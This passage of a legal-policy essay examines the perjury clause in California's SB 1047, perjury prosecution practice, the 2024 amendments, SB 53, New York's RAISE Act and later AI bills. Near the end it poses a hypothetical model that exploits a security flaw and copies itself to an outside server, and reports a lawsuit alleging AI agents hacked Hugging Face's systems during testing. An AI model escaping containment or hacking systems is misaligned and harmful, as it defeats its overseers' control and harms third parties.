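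Elsewhere, prosecutors have mostly not pursued false testimony. In 1998 a spokeswoman for Gil Garcetti, the Los Angeles County district attorney, said his office rarely prosecuted people for lying in court. Garcetti's policy manual warned that ignoring perjury made the justice system appear to condone liars. His office had not charged O.J. Simpson with perjury for testifying in a civil trial that he had never hit his former wife, although he had earlier pleaded no contest to abusing her.

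There are exceptions. In 2021 the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, by then under George Gascón, charged a sheriff's deputy with one count of perjury for allegedly lying about finding a gun in a car (*Sheriff's Deputy Charged With Perjury*, 2021).

### Lies on forms

Written filings are a closer match for SB 1047. *Voter Fraud in California* (Lavelle, Bedi and colleagues, 2025) is a State Library review of legal cases and news reports from the 2020 to 2024 election cycles. At least six of the people it covers faced perjury charges.

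| Accused | Subject of the case | Perjury charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in San Mateo County | Forging signatures on a referendum petition for $5 each | 10 counts each | Each pleaded guilty to two counts of perjury; two years in county jail |
| Would-be mayor of Hawthorne | Thousands of false voter registrations, and false nomination papers | Part of a 41-count case | No contest to three counts, including perjury; 60 days in jail |
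| Crescent City councilman | Claiming to live inside the city | Two counts | Perjury dropped; guilty of a false declaration of candidacy; two days in jail |
| Sheriff of Del Norte County | Giving a false home address when he ran for office | Charged | Felonies dropped; no contest to a misdemeanor; $1,000 fine |
| Candidate for San Luis Obispo County supervisor | False candidacy papers and fraudulent voting | Charged | No contest to two other felonies; 90 days in jail |

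Three of the six were convicted of perjury. The others pleaded guilty or no contest to different offences, so a count of perjury convictions would leave them out even though they were punished for false filings. The review by Lavelle and colleagues covers only voter fraud, so it doesn't measure how often other false filings lead to charges. Still, every lie in the table was about a fact the accused knew, such as an address or who had signed a petition.

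Smog checks are the closest parallel to a safety certification, because a business tests a machine against a public standard and signs the result for a regulator. In 2011 a technician in Los Angeles pleaded no contest to five counts of perjury by declaration and 20 other felonies. He and two associates had sold passing certificates for cars they had never tested. They used a method called "clean piping", which means testing a clean car in place of a dirty one. State records showed more than 15,000 fraudulent certificates under his licence number.

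The judge sentenced the technician to five years' probation and a year in county jail, which he had already served after credit for good behaviour. (The Downey Patriot used the word "prison" in its headline, but only one of the three men, an associate, went to prison.) The associates had used the technician's access code and licence number, and neither was convicted of perjury. The technician was the one licensed to sign the reports, much as the signing officer would have been the one at risk of prosecution under SB 1047.

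Prosecutors have also charged smog-check shop owners with perjury. During a crackdown in the early 1990s, state investigators bought four smog certificates for $60 each from a North Hollywood shop without bringing in the cars. The owner and his technician each faced 16 felony charges, including perjury, and a theoretical maximum of 56 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Suspected of Selling Fake Smog Certificates*. In Van Nuys, investigators watched a station owner pass two cars illegally, and prosecutors charged him with 12 felonies, including perjury, according to the Times' *Smog-Check Station Owner Is Arrested*.

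The actual sentences were much shorter than 56 years. Another shop owner and his son were about to stand trial for perjury and computer fraud when each pleaded guilty to one count of computer fraud. The father got seven months in jail, the longest term in the crackdown until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pair Get Jail Time for Phony Smog Certificates*.

Prosecutors can also choose other charges over perjury from the start. When California's Attorney General accused the owner and two managers of a San Jose electronics recycler of claiming $1 million for scrap they never recycled, the charges Recycling Today listed were for false documents, attempted fraud, forgery and mishandling hazardous waste. The U.S. Department of Justice charged nine people with conspiracy and false statements in a case over more than 1,300 fake smog checks.

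The owner of a two-person garage is in a very different position from the chief technology officer of an AI company. None of these cases involved an officer of a large company who relied on other people's work to certify that the company had met a standard of reasonableness. The smog cases would have given little guidance to a prosecutor bringing the first such case under SB 1047, because in those cases it was enough to prove that the car had not been at the garage.

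### Why prosecutors bring few cases

The main difficulty in prosecuting perjury is proving that the person knew the statement was false. Barry Pollack, then president of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the ABA Journal that people forget things and that two people can perceive the same event differently. California also doesn't let prosecutors prove falsity solely through one witness's contradiction, which rules out some cases that come down to one person's word against another's.

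Successful perjury prosecutions tend to involve facts the speaker could not have been mistaken about. In a federal case from the 1990s, a surgeon who worked as an expert witness pleaded guilty to lying about his degrees, his medical school and the number of states where he was licensed. He had presumably also given many disputable medical opinions, but his plea did not cover those.

Jurors can also make perjury hard to prosecute. Joshua Marquis, a district attorney in Oregon, thought they might forgive a white lie told for a loved one more readily than a lie told to commit fraud. Barry Melton, a defence lawyer in Lake County, said most of the perjury cases he had handled involved welfare fraud, which is fairly clear-cut compared with a custody dispute.

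Alonso wrote that prosecutors are busy with their own caseloads and rarely want to search complicated civil lawsuits for liars. E. Michael McCann, the district attorney of Milwaukee County, told the Los Angeles Times that pursuing perjury in civil cases would be a "bottomless pit" because lying in them was so common. Prosecutors often have a simpler remedy than a perjury charge. If a defendant lies about following the terms of his probation, Pollack said, the state can charge him with violating it.

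Only some of these reasons would have applied strongly to SB 1047. Proving that someone knew a certification was false would have been harder than in a smog case, at least where the dispute was about whether safeguards were reasonable. But the bottomless pit McCann described would not have existed, because only a few companies would have had to file certifications, and the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the annual ones. The smog cases show that prosecutors do bring perjury charges when a regulator looks for false certificates. If a false certification had come to light after a catastrophe, prosecutors would have made it a top priority.

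So the low overall rate of perjury prosecutions probably understates the risk to an officer who lied about an AI model. An honest officer can learn very little from that rate, because the cases prosecutors win are mostly about false statements that nobody could have made by accident.

### Does rarity answer the critics?

Brookings argued that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It said the penalty more often serves to emphasise the need to tell the truth. Brookings gave no figures, but the cases above are broadly consistent with its argument.

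If perjury prosecutions are rare, a signer is less likely to be charged and convicted, and a company's lawyer could reasonably consider the risk small. But rarity doesn't refute the claim that the law *could* send a person to jail, because perjury is a crime even if prosecutors seldom charge it. The founders' claim about unforeseen misuse is wrong however often California prosecutes perjury.

The rarity of perjury prosecutions can even help the critics' case. If most liars go unpunished, a prosecutor who brings a case has chosen one liar over many others, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with the lie. In *Testimony of Alan M. Dershowitz* (1998), the law professor called false statements some of the most selectively prosecuted of all crimes, and said the selection had little to do with how willful the lie was or how strong the evidence was. Several lawyers had the same worry about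 Lake County's unit, doubting that a district attorney's office would go after police officers who lied on its behalf as readily as it went after defendants.

Brookings reported a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use perjury charges adversarially under SB 1047. The Simpson case suggests how this might have happened. Gerald Uelmen, who had helped to defend Simpson, suspected that people who wanted him charged with perjury really wanted him in jail for murder, and said that this would be "the worst kind of selective prosecution". If an AI model had helped somebody kill thousands of people, the public would have wanted the developer punished, but SB 1047 made its safety duties civil rather than criminal. The sworn certification would have been the obvious place for a district attorney to look for a crime, and perjury might have become a substitute for an offence that the Legislature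 had decided not to create.

This argument is serious. Prosecutors would have had to prove a knowing lie, but that only partly answers it, because an honest officer could still have faced a long legal fight like Hedgecock's.

Ambition can also make prosecutors cautious. Garcetti's critics thought he was avoiding the Simpson perjury case partly because another defeat could hurt him at the next election. Laurie Levenson, a former federal prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel who investigated Clinton, had "one target and one mission." She said Starr did not have to worry about persuading a jury, since his evidence would go to Congress. A California district attorney bringing a perjury case over an SB 1047 filing would have had to persuade twelve jurors, against a company that could afford excellent lawyers.

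The argument also applies to many other laws. A prosecutor with a grudge could search an enemy's candidacy papers or driver's licence application for false statements, yet few people conclude that the state should stop asking for honest answers on them. SB 1047 differs because it combined a possible disaster, a famous defendant and a sworn statement that was partly a matter of opinion. The risk to any one officer would have been small but real.

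The other worry was that the clause could frighten honest people as well as liars. They might refuse to sign or, as a16z predicted, overwhelm the regulator with defensive disclosures. Pollack had a similar concern about Lake County, where he thought the perjury unit might make it harder for defendants to find witnesses willing to come to court.

Supporters of the clause could reply that it was meant to deter lying. Brookings wrote that intentionally lying about a safety protocol might deserve criminal liability because the possible harms were so large, even if the state seldom enforced it. People also keep signing sworn filings. Smog technicians, for example, must sign inspection reports to do their job, and the crackdowns on fake certificates did not make honest testing impossible.

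But the rarity of prosecutions weakens this reply. Uelmen told the Los Angeles Times that people lie on the witness stand because they think nobody will catch them, not because they have weighed the risk of a perjury charge. If so, a penalty the state hardly ever uses may do little to stop a dishonest officer. A careful officer would ask a lawyer, who would describe what the law allowed as well as what prosecutors usually did, so the clause could have weighed most heavily on the people least likely to lie.

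Most of that weight would have come from swearing to judgements rather than facts. The Legislature could have reduced it, and kept most of the clause's value, by borrowing the arrangement in AB 3064. The officer would then have sworn to which tests the company ran and what they found, and the state would have judged whether that was enough.

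## When was the perjury provision removed, and what replaced it?

Wiener announced on August 15, 2024 that he would drop the perjury clause, and the bill's text changed on August 19. The amended bill required an ordinary signed statement of compliance instead. His office described this as replacing a criminal penalty with a civil one. But the bill's main civil penalty applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, so a developer would have faced little civil penalty for a lie that caused neither. A deliberate lie might still have been a crime under an older law.

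### The August amendments

Wiener announced the change as the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee. His office said in a press release that the change was made because opponents had misrepresented the clause and because the threat of a civil penalty was enough to discourage developers from lying to the state. It also said the bill now contained no criminal penalties.

Neither reason is an admission that the critics had read the clause correctly. The first suggests a political motive. If the clause could be used only against people who lied, and prosecutors would rarely have used it anyway, it was probably losing the bill more support than it was worth. The second is a change of position, because in May Wiener had argued that the dangers justified criminal penalties for anyone who deliberately lied about them.

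In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin described the change more cautiously, writing that it "imposes no new criminal liability". Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill. He wrote that developers would send their statements to the Attorney General because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, and that the statements would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency". His wording does not rule out liability under criminal laws that already existed.

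Calvin attributed the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Campus Technology credited feedback from industry, "perhaps most notably from Anthropic", the AI company that makes Claude. It was crediting that feedback for the revisions as a whole, which does not establish that Anthropic or any other company asked to remove the perjury clause. Wiener said the amendments did not include every change stakeholders had requested but addressed the "core concerns from industry leaders".

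Other amendments in the same package did more than the perjury change to address the critics' better arguments. The most important replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every potential harm, which was close to a complaint Y Combinator's founders had made in June. He defined reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. An officer would still have had to make a judgement before signing, but about a standard that courts routinely apply.

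A second amendment changed when developers had to specify their tests. The bill had required them to do so before training, which Calvin wrote might not be possible because testing often involves trial and revision. The August version required a developer to record its tests and results before releasing the model, so an officer would have been vouching for tests the company had run rather than for a plan it might have had good reason to change.

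The amendments also narrowed developers' responsibility for what other people did with their models. Calvin wrote that if a criminal modified a safe model to be dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, the original developer would not have "caused" or "materially enabled" the harm. The amended bill made clear that such harm was excluded.

### The wording of the enrolled bill

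The Assembly amended the bill once more on August 22, and the enrolled bill, which went to the governor, is dated September 3, according to the California Legislature's list of versions. The perjury clause did not return. The official summary no longer mentions perjury, and a line beneath it reads "Local Program: NO". From February to July, the Legislature's lawyers had classed the bill as a state-mandated local program because of the perjury clause.

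Section 22603(f) of the enrolled bill required a developer to send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance" with section 22603 every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement had to contain much the same information as the July certification, but it no longer had to include the auditor's report, which the developer instead had to publish in redacted form.

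The officer would still have had to write about the hard questions that Ng and a16z had objected to, such as the size of a harm that had never happened. But without the words "under penalty of perjury", even a deliberately false statement of compliance would not have been perjury.

The new text was stricter in one respect. The July version had not specified who should sign the first certification, due within 30 days of a model's release, or what it should contain. Section 22603(h) of the enrolled bill required the same statement for the first certification as for the annual one, so a senior officer had to sign both and explain how they had checked compliance.

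The enrolled bill also left out the state's power to prescribe the format of the annual filing. Nothing in section 22603(f) would therefore have stopped an officer who had doubts from writing that, in her judgement and based on the evidence listed, the company had taken reasonable care.

### What a false statement would have cost

The enrolled text contains no penalty specifically for a developer's false statement of compliance, although the press release gave the impression that the bill now had a civil penalty for lying to the government. To penalize a false statement, the Attorney General would have had to argue that it violated section 22603(f), which required a developer to provide the outcome of its assessment, and then use the bill's general remedies.

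This argument would probably have succeeded, but the Attorney General could seek the main penalty, a percentage of the model's computing cost, only if the violation caused harm or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin presented this condition as a concession to stakeholders who feared "premature enforcement". The same package therefore removed the criminal penalty for lying and, in most cases where nobody had yet been harmed, the civil penalty too.

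Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing power to train a model, and its chief technology officer left a failed safety test out of the annual statement. If an employee reported the omission before any harm occurred, and the failed test did not point to an imminent danger, the percentage penalty would have been zero. The Attorney General could still have asked for legal fees and an injunction, perhaps an order to correct the statement. If criminals had exploited the weakness, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation. The state would still have had to connect the harm to a violation, which would have been easier to do with the company's poor safeguards than with the false statement.

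The bill also let the Attorney General seek damages, including punitive damages, which California allows in fraud cases. Fraud can be hard to prove, though, when the victim is a regulator that has lost no money.

Another clause, section 22607(a)(3), prohibited a developer from making "false or materially misleading statements related to its safety and security protocol", but only in a way that already violated another state law, so it did not make any new kind of statement unlawful. The clause was in the section on whistleblowers, and that section's special penalty covered only violations that would also breach the Labor Code. A false claim about a safety protocol ordinarily would not.

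One of the laws the clause pointed to was California's unfair competition law, which allows the Attorney General to seek up to $2,500 per violation. A fine of that size for one false filing would matter little to a company that spends $100 million training a model.

The bill treated a lying auditor more severely than a lying developer. An auditor could not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation" in the report on a developer, and Calvin listed civil penalties for this among the August changes. The penalties did not depend on the lie causing harm. The penalty clause set a limit of $10 million for related violations. It also set limits of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, but it tied both to the section on computing clusters, so it is unclear how they would have applied to auditors.

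Wiener's view that civil penalties would deter lying is therefore only partly convincing. The penalties were a serious financial threat only after a disaster, but the annual statement was meant to reveal problems before one.

The bill's provisions for exposing false statements may have been a better deterrent, because a chief technology officer who hid a failed test would have had to rely on the silence of everyone who had seen it. Employees could report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company could not punish them for it. Each developer also had to run an anonymous internal channel where staff could report false or misleading statements about the safety protocol. The company had to update the person who complained at least monthly, keep the records for seven years, and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors whom the complaint did not implicate.

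However, the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed the annual filings. Calvin listed the three responsibilities that passed to another agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Reviewing developers' statements was not one of them. The Attorney General would have received the statements and could have acted on them, but would have had no explicit duty to examine each one.

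### Criminal law outside the bill

Wiener's office was right that the August version contained no criminal penalties. But lying in a statement of compliance might still have been a crime under other laws, which the enrolled bill expressly left in force. Section 22606 provided that its remedies did not limit "the application of other laws", and section 22608 made the bill's duties cumulative with those under existing law.

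The most relevant other law is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged "instrument" for filing in a public office, where the law allows such a document to be filed. Calvin appears to have had this kind of law in mind, and it is why a corporation's false annual statement can be a felony in California even though nobody swears to it. A prosecutor could have argued that a statement of compliance sent to the Attorney General was also an instrument offered for filing. The defence could have replied that sending a report to a law enforcement office is different from filing a deed or a corporate record. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

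Removing the perjury clause would thus have mattered least to an officer who lied deliberately, the person it was aimed at. An officer who wrote that a model had passed a test, knowing it had failed, might have faced a felony charge with or without the clause.

The change would have mattered more to an officer who signed with no idea whether the company had complied. Section 125 treats an unqualified statement of that kind as a known falsehood, but that rule is part of perjury law. Section 115 requires the person to offer the document "knowingly", and a prosecutor would have found it harder to prove that a careless signer knew it was false.

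An honest officer faced very little legal risk both before and after the August change. The change removed the phrase "under penalty of perjury" from above the signature line, so a lawyer would no longer have had to explain it to a nervous executive signing a document about risks that experts could not agree on.

### Reactions, and the jail claim after August

An industry coalition acknowledged in a letter of August 23 that the amendment had removed the perjury penalty, but it still opposed the bill. This is consistent with the trade associations' objections in the spring, which were about vague duties and liability for other people's conduct and did not mention perjury. Most of those duties remained. The change should have mattered more to startup founders who had signed a letter because they feared jail.

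Brookings thought the switch to civil penalties might make little practical difference. If prosecutors almost never charge perjury, removing the charge changes few outcomes. That is a fair judgement about convictions, particularly since section 115 remained, but it is less persuasive about how companies would have behaved. In early August, a16z had predicted that lawyers would respond to the perjury clause by telling officers to list every conceivable risk, and such advice depends on what a law permits as well as how often it is enforced. The August amendments reduced the pressure to list every risk but didn't end it, because the statement still had to assess the same harms and a court could still review it after a catastrophe.

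Brookings still considered the jail claim common enough to rebut on September 27, almost six weeks after the clause was removed from the bill. Older material also stayed in circulation. The Chamber of Progress's campaign page quotes the perjury clause and is undated, so a reader could easily think the clause was in the bill Newsom vetoed.

Newsom's veto message did not mention perjury, jail or criminal penalties, although the jail claim may have influenced the campaign that preceded the veto.

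### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener returned to the subject in 2025 with SB 53, which this time punished false statements directly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37–0, compared with 32–1 for SB 1047 the year before. Newsom signed it that September as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

The law is mainly about disclosure. According to the California Legislature's digest, a large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how it uses national and international standards. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Because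 the law depends so heavily on what companies write, it needs some way to deal with false statements.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The rules do not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

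A sincere belief is a defence to perjury, but SB 53 protects a sincere false statement only if it was also reasonable. A company that honestly but carelessly told the public that its safeguards worked could have to pay a penalty, though nobody would go to jail for it under the act. The original worry that SB 1047 might punish an honest misjudgement therefore fits SB 53 somewhat better than it fitted the perjury clause.

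| | SB 1047, July 3, 2024 | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | The officer who signs | The company | The company |
| Is an honest but careless error covered? | No | The bill did not specify | Yes, if the statement was unreasonable |
| Does harm have to follow? | No | Yes, or an imminent threat, for the main penalty | No |
| Maximum penalty for the false statement | Four years for perjury | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

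The enrolled version of SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to wait for an injury or an imminent threat before seeking a penalty for a false statement. SB 53 has no such requirement. The penalty for a false statement that harms nobody is therefore higher than it would have been under the vetoed bill, but the maximum penalty after a disaster is much lower. For a model that cost $200 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $20 million for a first violation that caused harm, twenty times the limit under SB 53.

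New York's frontier AI law, like California's, punishes developers' false statements with fines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, called the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. As amended, it allows the state's Attorney General to sue large developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

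### The bills of December 2026

Criminal liability returned to California's AI debate on December 7, 2026, when legislators opened their new session with more than a dozen AI bills. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the proposals included criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human control. The two bills that drew the most attention concern oversight and the pace of development.

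Assembly Bill 1, from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53. In *RTFB*, a newsletter post on the two bills, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarised it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". Senate Bill 27, from Josh Becker, would limit how much computing power companies can use to have AI models build better ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Lexie White reported that developers would have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide their computing power between safety research and other work, and that independent evaluators would verify them.

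These bills address false statements differently from SB 1047. An evaluator who works inside a company can compare what the company reports with what it does, so the state relies less on an officer's fear of punishment. Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have visited once a year, and the state would otherwise have depended on the company's own statement or on a whistleblower.

Other bills in the package go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* attributed the proposed moratorium to Senator Jerry McNerney, who also proposed having outside evaluators continuously oversee AI development. According to White, Attorney General Rob Bonta supports a group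 of bills that includes one on "developer liability". White did not specify whether that liability would be criminal.

The perjury clause would have punished a knowingly false certification, while a law against losing control of a model could punish a company before anyone had signed or said anything. Suppose a model under test finds a flaw in its company's security and copies itself to an outside server. Under the July text of SB 1047, an officer would have risked jail only by later signing a certification she knew to be false, such as one that concealed the escape. The enrolled bill would have required the company to report the escape within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The escape could have led to a civil suit, but not to a prosecution under the bill.

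The reach of such a law would depend largely on the state of mind it required. California's Penal Code generally requires a crime to combine an act with either intent or criminal negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. If prosecutors had to prove that a developer meant to let a model escape, the law would hardly ever apply. If they had to prove criminal negligence, a jury would have to decide whether the company's precautions fell far below an acceptable standard. Ng's 2024 scenario, in which a prosecutor uses hindsight to attack sincere safeguards, fit SB 1047 poorly but could fit an offence based on negligence. If the law required neither intent nor negligence, a developer could be guilty even after taking every known precaution.

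The choice also affects what companies tell the state. A developer punished only for lying has a reason to report an escape truthfully. Punishing the escape itself gives the developer a stronger reason to prevent it, but also a reason not to report it if prevention fails. Legislators could reduce this problem by offering leniency to companies that report promptly.

There is still a serious argument for punishing the outcome, because a rule against lying cannot reach a company that is reckless and honest about it. Under SB 1047, an officer could, without committing perjury, have truthfully certified that a model might cause mass casualties and that its safeguards might fail. If the model then escaped because the company had neglected basic containment, only the civil duties would have applied. People who think losing control of a powerful model could be catastrophic may reasonably want a stronger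 deterrent than a fine.

Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges both kinds of wrongdoing. White reported Bonta's claim that the company failed to properly secure and monitor its models during testing, and that its AI agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a result. Focal News reported that the suit also accuses OpenAI of not promptly disclosing the episode and related incidents. The case is civil, so it cannot result in jail time. A criminal law on escaped models would address the first accusation. The 2024 perjury clause would have been relevant only to something like the second, and only if an officer had signed a false certification about it.
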